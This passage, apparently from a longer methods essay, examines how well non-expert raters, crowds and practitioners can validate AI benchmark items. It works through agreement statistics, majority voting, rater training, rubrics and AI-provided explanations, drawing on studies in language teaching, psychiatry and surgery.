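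Reiter argues that non-expert raters become less suitable as AI-generated texts improve. The evidence is a study in which therapists and lay people rated "reflections", short statements in which a therapist restates what a client has said. The two groups' ratings had a correlation of 0.74 for reflections by the language model GPT-2, but only 0.44 for those by its more capable successor, GPT-3. Reiter suggests that the remaining problems were more subtle or that GPT-3's fluency misled the lay raters. Läubli and colleagues make a similar point about translation, where the studies that supported using crowd workers had tested older, weaker systems.

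A simpler explanation for part of the fall in correlation may be that GPT-3's reflections varied less in quality. If nearly all of them were good, the two groups had fewer differences to agree about, and the correlation could have fallen even if the lay raters did not miss a larger share of the faults than before.

The study also found that a text's rating can depend on the other texts in the evaluation. Both groups rated the same therapist-written reflections lower when they appeared alongside GPT-3's instead of GPT-2's, and the effect was considerably stronger for lay people. A developer who compares a new system with a human reference should therefore collect new ratings of the reference instead of reusing old ones.

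When texts improve, non-experts can choose the right system but still underestimate how much better it is. Suppose new versions of systems A and B have no clarity faults but still have 20 and 80 teaching faults. Non-experts who notice a quarter of these would find 5 in A and 20 in B, so they would now correctly prefer A. But they would see a difference of 15 faults where practitioners see 60, and chance could easily hide the smaller difference in a small sample of lesson plans. Practitioners may therefore find a large difference between two good systems even when non-experts find none.

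## What agreement among raters does and does not show

A developer who has only non-experts' ratings can check whether the raters agree with each other, but not whether they agree with practitioners. Developers often report the level of agreement as evidence about the items or the raters. That level depends heavily on how common flaws are and how much of the scale the raters use, and it cannot show by itself whether the raters are right.

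### Correcting agreement for chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It can be high even if neither rater reads the items. Two raters who each pass 95% of items at random will agree about 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²).

Cohen's kappa corrects for this when two raters judge the same items:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Kappa is calculated from Po, the observed agreement, and Pe, the agreement expected if each rater passed and flagged the same number of items but chose them at random. Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly. For the two raters who never read the items, it is about 0, because Po and Pe are both about 90.5%.

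Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and De is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole set. Alpha works with any number of raters, even when some ratings are missing, which is why Edgell and colleagues used it for the L2-Bench pilot.

On a five-point scale, the developer also has to decide how much worse a large disagreement is than a small one. In the pilot, Edgell and colleagues squared the distance between ratings, so a 3 against a 5 counted four times as much as a 4 against a 5. The formula they give for the practitioner study uses the plain distance, so the larger disagreement counts only twice as much. Alphas from the two studies would therefore be hard to compare even if everything else were the same.

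By a common convention, ratings count as reliable if their alpha is above 0.80 and unreliable if it is below 0.667. These thresholds do not depend on how the developer wants to use the ratings.

### When flaws are rare

Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench*, tested how well language models write benchmark questions. As a check, two people independently examined 150 of the questions, 25 from each of six models, and said whether each had a fatal flaw. Both raters gave complete labels for 146 questions. They agreed on 97.3% of these, and at least one of them flagged five. Those two figures imply the following counts:

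| Verdicts | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both raters flagged a fatal flaw | 1 |
| Only one rater flagged a fatal flaw | 4 |
| Both raters passed the question | 141 |

The raters gave 292 verdicts in total, 6 flags and 286 passes. For two raters and two possible verdicts, the formula for alpha becomes

α = 1 − (N − 1) × D / (F × P)

where N is the number of verdicts, D the number of questions on which the raters disagreed, F the number of flags and P the number of passes. Here it gives

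α = 1 − (291 × 4) / (6 × 286) = 0.32

Cohen's kappa comes out at 0.32 or 0.33, depending on which rater made the four unmatched flags.

The raw agreement is high because the raters passed nearly everything. Between them they flagged five questions as flawed, but they agreed on only one of those. If the same four disagreements had occurred in a set where half the verdicts were flags, raw agreement would still be 97.3%, but alpha would be 0.95. The practitioners' pass/fail verdicts on L2-Bench show the same pattern.

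Alpha is also unstable when flaws are rare. The table shows how alpha would change if a single verdict on one of the five questions were different.

| Flagged by both | Flagged by one | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 96.6% | −0.01 |
| 1 | 4 | 97.3% | 0.32 |
| 2 | 3 | 97.9% | 0.56 |

One changed verdict could have moved alpha to roughly zero or to a respectable 0.56. A developer in this position should publish the counts as well as the coefficient. The counts also show how often a second rater confirms a flag, which is more useful in practice. In this audit, two of the six flags had a match.

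### When most ratings are 4 or 5

Five-point ratings cause a similar problem if raters use only part of the scale. Suppose two raters score 100 rubrics using only 4s and 5s, in equal numbers. They give the same score to half of the rubrics and differ by one point on the rest. Their scores are always close, but alpha is about 0 because two people choosing between 4 and 5 at random would agree as often. If the ratings were spread evenly from 1 to 5 and the raters still differed by one point on half of the rubrics, alpha with squared distances would be about 0.88.

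The raters in the first case may have good judgement despite the low alpha. Perhaps the rubrics are all good and differ little in quality. Even so, the ratings are of little use for deciding which rubrics to revise.

Edgell and colleagues partly attribute the pilot's alpha of −0.01 to this effect, but their other figures suggest it was not the main cause. The criteria ratings had a standard deviation of 0.99, so two ratings drawn at random from the whole set would typically differ by about 1.4 points (the root mean square, which gives extra weight to large gaps). An alpha near zero means that two teams rating the same item differed by about as much, so the teams were far apart.

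### Raters can agree and still be wrong

Suppose a set of 100 items contains 10 with confusing instructions and another 20 with teaching errors that only an experienced teacher would notice. Two careful students each flag the 10 confusing items and pass the other 90. Their raw agreement is 100% and their alpha is 1, although they missed 20 of the 30 flawed items.

A practitioner who flags all 30 would agree with either student on 80% of the items, with a kappa of 0.41, so the students agree much more with each other than with the practitioner. No one could detect this from the students' ratings alone, because students who lack the same knowledge pass the same flawed items.

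The same doubt applies to the 141 questions that both raters passed in the BenchBench audit. The benchmark covers computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's thoughts, but Zheng and colleagues describe the audit without giving the raters' backgrounds. If neither rater could check the answer to a medical question, their agreement that it had no fatal flaw would be weak evidence. The project's automatic checks removed about 11% of all questions, while the raters flagged 3.4% of their sample. These figures need not match, because the automatic checks also removed questions that were merely hard to score, but the difference is a reason not to treat 97.3% agreement as proof that nearly all the questions were sound.

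### Four reasons for low agreement

Low agreement is just as hard to interpret, because it has at least four possible causes.

| Cause | How it could arise in L2-Bench | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | Students guess whether beginners could manage an activity | Practitioners agree about the same items |
| Different severity | One rater gives a 5 to any usable rubric, while another saves it for a faultless one | One rater scores the same items consistently lower than others do |
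| An ambiguous item | The task does not give the learner's level, so raters imagine different learners | Raters describe the task differently, and agree better after a rewrite |
| Real professional disagreement | Some teachers explain a grammar rule first, while others let learners work it out from examples | Practitioners understand the item in the same way but give opposing reasons |

Differences in severity between raters can push alpha well below zero. The BenchBench raters also scored each question from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and their alphas were 0.02 for the correctness of the answer key, −0.22 for format, −0.43 for whether the question could be solved and −0.88 for ambiguity. Zheng and colleagues attribute these values to the raters using the scale differently and to scores clustering at the top. Raters who scored at random would have an alpha of about 0, so −0.88 needs a systematic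 explanation. If one rater gave all 146 questions a 5 and the other gave them all a 4, alpha would be −0.99. The raters may therefore have had much the same opinion of the questions but given them different scores.

A developer who pilots a task with student raters can often detect severity by comparing the raters' averages on the same items. The other three causes of disagreement are much harder to tell apart. Suppose three students give a lesson plan's rubric a 2, a 4 and a 5. They may not know what the lesson needs, may have understood the task differently, or may have taken sides in a dispute that also divides teachers. Adding more students would give a better estimate of how much students disagree, but would not explain why.

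A study that uses only practitioners as raters can show that they disagree about an item, but not whether students would have disagreed more.

### What Cronbach's alpha measured in the pilot

Edgell and colleagues took the pilot's Cronbach's alpha of 0.95 as a sign that the items measure a common concept. Whether that inference holds depends on what alpha measures when the respondents are raters.

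Cronbach's alpha is usually a statistic for exams and questionnaires. If some students do well on most questions and others do badly on most, alpha is high, and the exam ranks the students consistently. In the pilot, the eight teams took the place of the students and the benchmark items took the place of the exam questions. The pilot's formula is

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores)

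where k is the number of items. An item's variance is how much the teams' ratings of that item vary, and a team's total score is the sum of all its ratings.

Suppose every rating has four parts:

rating = overall mean + team severity + item effect + error

The item effect is how much better or worse an item is than average. Vr is the variance in severity between teams, and Ve is the variance of the errors.

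1. For any one item, the item effect is the same for every team, so it adds nothing to the variation between teams. The item's variance is Vr + Ve, and the sum over all items is k(Vr + Ve).
2. A team's total includes its severity k times, once for each item, plus k separate errors. The variance of the totals is therefore k²Vr + kVe. The item effects again add the same amount to every team's total, so they make no difference.
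3. Putting both results into the formula and simplifying gives α = kVr / (kVr + Ve).

Cronbach's alpha here measures only how consistently the ratings order the teams from strict to lenient, not the quality of the items. If one team gave every item a 3, another gave every item a 4 and a third gave every item a 5, alpha would be exactly 1, even if nobody had read the items.

With hundreds of items, small differences in severity between teams are enough to produce a high α. For α = 0.95 and k = 325, Vr has to be only about 5.5% of Vr + Ve. Edgell and colleagues used only items with at least three ratings, so k may have been nearer 250, which would raise the figure to about 7%. Given the overall spread of the ratings, 5.5% corresponds to a standard deviation between teams of at most about 0.23 points. The teams' averages ranged from 3.27 to 4.34, so they differed in severity by more than enough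 to explain the high α.

The number of items also explains why alpha was much higher for the whole pilot than for most single competencies. In the table, severity stays at 5.5% and only the number of items changes.

| Number of items | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|
| 9, as for tracking progress | 0.34 |
| 27, the average for a competency | 0.61 |
| 325, the whole pilot | 0.95 |

Actual values will vary around these, especially with only eight teams, and the pilot's value for tracking progress was −0.78. But the overall value can be high without a common concept behind the items. The pilot's result is what one would expect if the teams differed in strictness and otherwise did not agree.

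The missing data add further uncertainty because Edgell and colleagues do not specify which average they used to fill the gaps. Using a team's own average makes that team look more consistent than it was, which raises alpha. Using the other teams' average for the item makes a team that skipped many items look typical, which can lower alpha.

They argue that such problems do not affect their conclusion because an alpha of 0.95 is already excellent. This reasoning is circular, since the problems are reasons to doubt the 0.95.

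### When severity does drop out

In the later paper on the practitioner study, Edgell and colleagues defend the use of Cronbach's alpha. They point out that Krippendorff's alpha falls when one rater is consistently stricter than another, and say that Cronbach's alpha is "mathematically invariant" to such differences. If so, Cronbach's alpha could detect a shared sense of quality among raters who differ in strictness.

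This is true if the developer arranges the data the other way round, with tasks as the respondents and raters in the place of exam questions. The same derivation then gives

α = mVq / (mVq + Ve)

where m is the number of raters and Vq is the variance in quality between tasks. A strict rater lowers every task's total by the same amount, so severity drops out. A high value would mean that the raters put the tasks in much the same order, which is what the developers wanted to know.

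The pilot paper, however, defines k as the number of items, with variances to match, so its 0.95 depends on severity rather than item quality. The defence applies to it only if the developers' calculation differed from their published formula.

The practitioner study's values of 0.53 for authenticity and 0.61 for the criteria are harder to interpret, because Edgell and colleagues repeat the formula there without defining k. As a rough check using their own estimates, the pilot's version of the formula would give about 0.99 for both questions with a complete set of ratings for 474 items, far above the reported values. The developers may have arranged the data differently, or missing ratings may have changed the result, since each practitioner rated only six or seven items. Without knowing which, a reader cannot tell whether 0.53 describes the tasks or the practitioners.

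### Separating strict raters from weak items

A statistical model that estimates each source of variation is a better tool than either coefficient for this purpose. Edgell and colleagues used one in the practitioner study, but included only a term for the rater:

rating = overall mean + rater severity + everything else

For authenticity, they estimated a variance of 0.158 for severity and 0.436 for everything else. For the criteria, the figures were 0.163 and 0.340.

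The model has no term for the item, so its estimates would be the same whether nearly all of the 0.436 came from real differences between tasks or all of it was error. In the first case, practitioners would agree closely on which tasks are better, allowing for differences in their strictness. In the second, they would not agree at all.

Adding one solves this:

rating = overall mean + rater severity + item effect + error

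If the variance of the item effect is large compared with the error, practitioners recognise many of the same differences in quality. To estimate the terms separately, a developer needs several people to rate the same item and each person to rate several items. The 1,447 practitioner ratings largely meet this condition, although they are sparse. Edgell and colleagues planned a model with both terms, and one for the competency, before the study began.

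An item term would also give a fairer estimate of severity. Practitioners received items from competencies that matched their background, so someone who saw only the weaker competencies could look strict in a model that ignores the items.

Even the fuller model's error term includes both carelessness and raters' lasting opinions about particular items. If a teacher always gives low marks to lessons that start with a grammar rule, the model treats that preference as error, just like a slip of the mouse. Having some people rate the same items again a few weeks later would help to separate the two, because only a lasting preference should reappear.

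### Three psychiatrists who disagreed

The most detailed evidence of disagreement between experts comes from mental health. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 requests in the voice of people in distress and collected an answer to each from four language models. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the rubric and practising together, then rated all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written each one. Afterwards, they explained their reasoning in interviews.

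Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with an intraclass correlation (ICC), here the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or from error. Edgell and colleagues also report an ICC, but theirs is the share that comes from differences in rater severity, so a high value indicates disagreement among raters.

All eight qualities had an ICC below 0.40, which the usual guideline treats as poor. The ICC ranged from 0.087 for being clear about the limits of an AI system to 0.295 for listening to the user, and it was 0.204 for clinical correctness.

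The psychiatrists' average ratings differed, and so did their priorities in the interviews:

| Psychiatrist | Average rating | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.19 | Whether the answer could hurt someone |
| B | 3.76 | Whether the person would go on to seek help |
| C | 3.64 | Whether the answer suits the person's culture and circumstances |

The raters disagreed more about some of the most dangerous subjects. Their ratings differed from each answer's average by about 0.60 points on suicidal thoughts and 0.57 on self-harm, compared with 0.46 on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is statistically significant but fairly small, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.26 points. Jafari and colleagues emphasize suicide and self-harm as the subjects of greatest disagreement, although disagreement about hallucinations was marginally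 higher in their table.

The ratings for limits show how such a disagreement can arise. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4. C explained that an answer earned a high rating only if it explicitly reminded the person that it came from an AI system and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

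Jafari and colleagues see this as a conflict of values that better measurement cannot resolve. Their view is only partly convincing, because the rubric combined two requirements that a developer could separate. One criterion could cover whether the answer includes a statement that it comes from an AI system, and another whether it recommends professional help. Both psychiatrists would probably agree on whether an answer met each one. They would still disagree about whether the explicit reminder should be compulsory, but the developer could then see that disagreement and decide what to do about it.

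The harm ratings are harder to interpret. Jafari and colleagues describe C as consistently more critical of the answers' quality and more alert to their dangers, but their paper contradicts itself about the direction of the harm scales. In the methods, 5 is the best score for every quality, while the analysis treats a high harm score as a sign of more danger. C's averages on the two harm scales were 4.73 and 4.78. If 5 means best, C thought the answers unusually safe, which does not fit the description. Because these ratings are so close to the top of the scale, the low ICCs for harm may also partly reflect a lack of variation between answers.

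The study included only three psychiatrists, so it cannot show how common each outlook is in the profession. The interviews took place after the ratings, so the explanations may make the decisions seem more orderly than they were. The study does show that training, experience and a shared rubric do not guarantee agreement. A developer who sees a low alpha in a pilot with student raters therefore cannot assume that practitioners would have produced a high one.

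### Using disagreement to find problems

The education researchers Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger argue in *Beyond Agreement* (2025) that developers should stop treating agreement as a test to pass, and that consensus alone is not enough for complex and subjective data. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), by Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, recommends using agreement to find where raters differ and to refine definitions, instead of applying a fixed threshold such as a kappa of 0.8. It also recommends that researchers report the raters' expertise and how disagreements were settled, and that they allow several labels for one item where a single label would hide a real difference of opinion.

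In a pilot, a list of the 20 items with the widest range of ratings is more useful to a developer than an overall alpha of −0.01, which doesn't show what to fix. An item rated 3, 3 and 3 has the same average as one rated 1, 3 and 5, but the second is more likely to contain something that raters understood differently.

Edgell and colleagues planned something similar for the practitioner study. Experts would review any item that showed certain warning signs, including ratings with a standard deviation above 2.0. They set this threshold high to avoid excluding too many items, but ratings of 1, 3 and 5 have a standard deviation of exactly 2.0 and would not have triggered a review. Ranking the items by disagreement and reviewing as many as time allows would catch such cases.

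Edgell and colleagues cite this work when they take the practitioners' disagreement as a sign that teaching is complex. But disagreement supports such a conclusion only after a developer has examined the items and found out why raters differed.

They also describe the LLM judge's agreement with the practitioners' majority verdict as "strong validity evidence". This agreement shows that the judge can reproduce practitioners' verdicts fairly well, which is useful. But if most practitioners overlook a problem, a judge that agrees with them will overlook it too.

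Thomas, Borchers and colleagues recommend two further kinds of evidence that do not depend on agreement: whether the ratings predict the outcome that matters, and whether AI systems trained on those ratings help students learn more than a reasonable alternative would. Edgell and colleagues leave learning outcomes outside the scope of L2-Bench, and studies of such outcomes are slow and expensive. A developer could run a small one by having teachers use high-scoring and low-scoring lesson plans with similar classes, then testing what the learners can do. If the high-scoring plans worked no better, the developer would have reason to question the rubric, even if the raters had agreed closely.

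## When more raters, training or tools help

Developers who doubt their raters can recruit more of them, train them, give them a rubric or a reference answer, or let them ask an AI system. Whether any of this helps depends on why the raters make mistakes. Some mistakes are accidents, such as misreading a task or clicking the wrong number, and these fall on different items for different raters. Others happen because most of the raters don't know a particular thing, so they make the same mistake on the same item.

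### Majority votes

Suppose nine students each decide whether an item is flawed, and the developer accepts the majority verdict. If each student is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right whenever at least five of the nine are:

P = sum over k from 5 to 9 of C(9, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(9 − k)

Here C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick the k students who are right.

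| Accuracy of one student | Majority of 9 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

Majority voting improves accuracy when each rater is right more than half the time, and reduces it when each is right less than half the time. Accuracy varies from item to item, so raters who are right most of the time overall can still fall below chance, to 0.4 for example, on errors they lack the knowledge to see.

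For example, suppose students review 80 sound items and 20 with teaching errors. Each student correctly passes 90% of the sound items but flags only 30% of the flawed ones. On average, one student judges 78 of the 100 items correctly, and a majority vote of nine students judges about 82 correctly. The whole gain comes from the sound items, nearly all of which the majority passes. On the flawed items, accuracy falls from 30% to about 10%, so the majority flags about 2 of the errors, compared with 6 for a single student.

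The developer could instead send an item to an expert if any of the nine students flags it. That would catch about 19 of the 20 errors, but the expert would also receive about 49 sound items. This rule would save some expert time, though much less than the vote appeared to.

### When raters share their mistakes

These figures assume that students make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful if they took the same courses or have just read the same persuasive reference answer.

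For ratings on a scale, the cost of shared mistakes is easy to calculate. Let V be the variance of one rater's error and r the correlation between any two raters' errors. The average of n ratings has an error variance of V × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. With m independent raters, it would be V / m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent raters that the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

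| Correlation between errors | 5 raters | 25 raters | 100 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 25 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

With a correlation of 0.3, 25 raters are worth about three independent ones, and adding more raters can never raise that above 1/r, or about 3.3. The formula also leaves out any error that is the same on every item. If all the students rate half a point too generously, their average will be half a point too high.

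A developer cannot work out r from the students' ratings alone, because agreement does not show whether they are right.

### Weighting raters without known answers

A simple vote counts a careless rater as much as a careful one. In 1979, the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene proposed a way to give better raters more weight even when nobody knows the right answers. Their method works in rounds:

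1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each rater with the provisional answers to estimate how often that rater flags flawed items and passes sound ones.
3. Work out the answers again, this time giving more weight to the raters who did well in step 2.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

*Cheap and Fast* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) sets out how to weight raters' votes by their accuracy. In the simplest version, a rater with accuracy a gets a weight of log(a / (1 − a)). This is 2.20 at an accuracy of 0.9 and 0.41 at 0.6, so one rater at 0.9 outvotes five at 0.6. A rater who guesses gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their "flawed" verdict counts as evidence that the item is sound.

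The method works well if most raters are right about most items and a few are careless, but it fails when most of them share a misconception, because the provisional answers then contain it. In the earlier set of 100 items, 10 have confusing instructions and 20 have teaching errors. Nine students flag only the confusing items, while a tenth rater, who used to teach, flags all 30. The majority verdict is that 10 items are flawed, so the students look perfect and the former teacher seems to have raised 20 false alarms. Step 3 therefore gives the least weight to the only competent rater, and the provisional answers never change.

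The calculation also assumes that raters' mistakes are independent given the true answer. Nine students who share a misconception count as nine separate pieces of evidence, so the method can assign a probability close to 100% to a wrong answer.

Snow and colleagues cite a review by Albert and Dodd that found various weaknesses in models of this kind and stressed the need for a trusted standard. Snow and colleagues estimated each worker's accuracy from items that experts had labelled. This improved on a simple vote by about 4.0 percentage points on one task and 3.4 on another, but in each test the model had learned from expert labels for 95% of the items, far more than a developer who is short of experts would have.

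### Language tasks where a crowd matched experts

Pooling non-expert answers works very well on some tasks. Snow and colleagues had crowd workers repeat five language tasks that experts had already done, with ten workers per item. They paid about $26 for 21,690 answers.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Rate the emotions in a headline | The average of four workers matched one expert |
| Rate how similar two words are | Ten workers' average had a correlation of 0.95 with earlier ratings |
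| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | Vote of ten was 89.7% correct |
| Decide which of two events came first | Vote of ten was 94% correct |
| Choose the meaning of "president" in a passage | Vote of ten was 99.4% correct |

On the last task, the vote differed from the expert label for only one of 177 passages. That label turned out to be wrong, and the workers had voted nine to one against it.

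The finding that four workers equal one expert is less impressive than it sounds, because experts differ a good deal about the emotions in a headline. One expert's ratings had a correlation of only about 0.6 with the average of the others. Averaging removed the workers' accidental errors but not the single expert's. The number of workers needed varied by emotion, from two for anger to nine for surprise, and even ten did not match an expert on fear.

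All five tasks depend on ordinary reading. The experts had more practice at labelling, but they knew no more about the word "president" than the workers did. The workers' mistakes were therefore mostly accidents, which a vote among the workers removes.

### Surgical videos and the limits of a crowd

Crowds have often done well at rating surgeons' skill, even though the task seems to require a lot of knowledge. *Crowdsourcing in health and medical research* (2020), a systematic review, reports that 16 of 17 studies found crowd ratings of surgical skill effective compared with experts', but it graded the evidence for a correlation between the two as low quality.

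In one successful study, *Crowd sourced assessment of technical skill* (2015), 49 surgeons performed two basic exercises with a surgical robot, outside the operating theatre. Thirty crowd workers and three experts rated a video of each performance. Cronbach's alpha between the crowd's average scores and the experts' was 0.84 for one exercise and 0.92 for the other, which implies correlations of at least 0.72 and 0.85.

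The results were very different for a difficult operation, the keyhole removal of the oesophagus. In *Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy*, Ketel, Klarenbeek and colleagues (2023) used 64 clips from eight of these operations. More than 30 crowd workers and two expert surgeons scored each clip from 4 to 20. The crowd finished in less than two days, while the experts, who also assessed the full-length videos, took three and a half months.

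Both groups gave an average score of 14.34. But the experts' scores for individual clips ranged from 7.50 to 19.50, while the crowd's ranged only from 12.84 to 15.63, and agreement between the two groups was poor (an intraclass correlation of 0.18). Averaging over 30 people narrows the range by removing random errors, but any real differences the crowd had noticed would have remained. The crowd gave nearly every clip a middling score, and its overall average happened to match the experts'. Similar averages from students and practitioners on L2-Bench could hide the same problem.

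The experts also assessed each full operation with a longer, more technical form. Their clip scores correlated with this assessment at 0.76, and the crowd's at 0.19. Both figures are based on only eight operations, and the first is probably higher because the same surgeons did both ratings. The experts' scores are also an imperfect standard, since they showed no clear relationship with the surgical team's experience.

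*Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy* (Olsen, Konge and colleagues, 2023) tested whether lay people could distinguish surgeons by experience level. The researchers showed 149 volunteers five-minute clips of simulated prostate surgery and asked whether they would trust the doctor to operate on them. The volunteers said yes to 49% of the clips of novices, who had never performed robotic surgery, and to 52% of the clips of surgeons experienced in the operation. The volunteers' scores separated novices from experienced surgeons in only one of three parts of the operation. The 25 volunteers with some healthcare training, mostly care workers and nurses, gave scores slightly further from the surgeon raters' scores than the other volunteers did.

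Medical students did no better. In *Medical Students Cannot Assess Robotic Surgeons Performing Radical Prostatectomy* (Olsen, Konge and colleagues, 2024), 50 students rated the same procedures. Their agreement with the two experienced surgeons was 0.29 on full-length videos and −0.13 on five-minute clips, and they could not distinguish the skill levels in either. Each video received only two to nine ratings, so random errors were less likely to cancel out than in the crowd studies. The results are still discouraging for benchmarks checked by students of the field, since this study is the closest parallel.

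In their study of lay people, Olsen and colleagues suggest that earlier crowds succeeded at rating surgeons because the exercises were simple and the surgeons differed greatly in skill. Large differences in skill raise the correlation between the crowd's scores and the true ones even when the raters are no more accurate. If the surgeons' true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and the crowd's errors have a standard deviation of 2, the correlation is 0.83. If the standard deviation of the true scores is only 1 point, the correlation falls to 0.45. A developer who tests student raters on a mixture of excellent and terrible lesson plans will therefore overestimate how well they will rate model-drafted plans, which are usually much closer in quality.

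Crowd workers can sometimes judge skill in real surgery as well as in exercises. Olsen and colleagues mention an earlier study in which crowd workers detected differences in skill in real prostate operations. But in *Crowdsourced assessment of ureteroscopy with laser lithotripsy video feed does not correlate*, a study of kidney-stone surgery, 487 crowd workers matched the experts only on how well the surgeon retrieved the stones. The five experts also barely agreed with one another, so the videos may not have shown enough for anyone to judge the other skills.

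Crowds have done best when the evidence is visible and ordinary experience is enough to interpret it. Anyone can see that an instrument keeps missing its target or that a surgeon has removed a stone, but fewer people can tell when a confident-looking surgeon is cutting in the wrong place. In a language-teaching benchmark, asking 30 students is a good way to find out whether instructions are ambiguous, but 30 may be no better than three at judging whether an activity suits the class.

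### What training changes

Training mainly reduces disagreement about how to use the scale. In a norming session, raters score the same examples, compare their scores and discuss the differences until they apply similar standards.

Research on language tests suggests that training makes raters more consistent but not equally strict. In a 1998 study, Sara Weigle compared eight experienced and eight inexperienced markers of English placement essays. Before training, the inexperienced markers were harsher and less consistent. Training narrowed the gap and made most markers more consistent, but significant differences in severity remained. In a 2016 study by Larry Davis, 20 experienced English teachers scored recordings from a speaking test before and after training. Their scores moved closer to one another's and to the test's reference scores, but their severity changed little.

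The raters in these studies knew the language they were judging, so the training only had to teach them the scale. Teaching raters missing subject knowledge in a few hours is much harder. The crowd workers in the oesophagus study watched a training video and compared a good performance with a poor one, and the L2-Bench students had five hours of in-person training. Neither group's ratings reliably separated good work from bad.

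Differences in severity also persist among experts. The two surgeons in Olsen's study of lay people practised on videos and discussed their scores until they agreed on a standard, but one still tended to score the study's videos several points lower than the other. To correct for this, a developer can have raters score some of the same items and adjust for differences in their averages, which costs less than holding more meetings.

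Norming can make shared mistakes worse. If the trainer presents a lesson plan as excellent because it opens with a grammar rule, every student may learn to reward grammar rules. Their ratings will agree more often, but their errors will be more correlated, so adding raters will improve accuracy less. Higher agreement after training is therefore weak evidence of accuracy unless the developer tests the students on items that practitioners have judged and the trainer has not discussed.

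Training is more promising for narrow checks that need little background knowledge. Students can learn in an hour to check whether a task supplies the facts its criteria rely on, but not to judge what a class of nervous beginners can manage.

### Rubrics and reference answers

A rubric can supply knowledge that the rater lacks. If a dietitian writes a criterion that an answer about Crohn's disease should warn against high-fibre foods, a student who did not know this can still check for the warning. The result then depends heavily on who wrote the rubric.

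Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, measured how much the kind of rubric matters. They collected 1,147 pairs of AI answers in which one answer was known to be better, and had people write a rubric for each request without seeing the answers. For 100 of the pairs, two human raters and a Gemini model chose the better answer, first with one kind of rubric, then with the other. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

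| Rater | With a human-written rubric | With a model-generated rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

The pairs were deliberately difficult. In many of them, the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary answers. The human raters always had a rubric, so it is unclear whether the generated rubrics misled them or merely failed to help. The results for Gemini 3 Flash on the full set suggest that the rubrics merely failed to help. It chose correctly 56.4% of the time with no rubric, 58.0% with one it had generated and 85.3% with a human-written one.

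The generated rubrics left out much of what people thought essential. Across five generation methods, they included between 26% and 54% of the requirements in the human-written rubrics, and more than half of their criteria matched none of those requirements. The matching rules were strict, so some of the extra criteria may have been sensible additions.

One request read "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". It gave no interest rate, and the human-written rubric required the answer to ask for one. The generated rubric checked the arithmetic instead. It therefore favoured an answer that assumed a rate of 3% over one that asked for the rate, so a rater who followed it carefully would have made the wrong choice.

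The experiment shows that capable raters perform poorly with a poor rubric, so a developer cannot rely on raters' general ability to make up for what a model left out. It does not show that a student with a teacher's rubric would reach 92% on lesson plans, because the two raters were experienced in evaluating language models and the requests covered general subjects such as coding and science.

Similarly, a reference answer replaces a question about the subject ("Is this advice right?") with one about matching ("Does this agree with the advice supplied?"), which a careful reader can often answer. But the rater will then repeat any mistake in the reference. Suppose 10 of 100 reference answers are wrong, and raters judge correctly whether an answer matches its reference 95% of the time. One rater will judge about 86 of the 100 answers correctly, and a majority vote of nine raters about 90.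 Adding more raters won't raise the total above 90, because nearly all of them will follow the wrong references on the other 10.

Matching answers against a reference also penalises good answers that take a different approach. This is a serious drawback in teaching, where two sound lesson plans may have little in common.

Rubrics and reference answers help people score an AI system's answers. They are much less useful for validation, where the developer wants people to check the rubrics and reference answers.

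### Help from an AI system

Students may also ask a language model to explain an item, whether or not the developer allows it. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how such explanations affect people who cannot check them. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

The researchers asked 623 lay people to decide whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images with and without the help of an AI system, which was right about ten of them. Everyone who had help saw the system's prediction. Some also saw a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced it, similar images, or an explanation by a language model. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

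| Help | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language model's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), a summary from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, gives the figures in the last row as "about 13%" and "about 21%". These are percentage points, not proportions of the original accuracy. Explanations helped overall only because the AI system was right five times out of six. If the effects stayed the same, explanations would lower overall accuracy once the system was right less than about 61% of the time.

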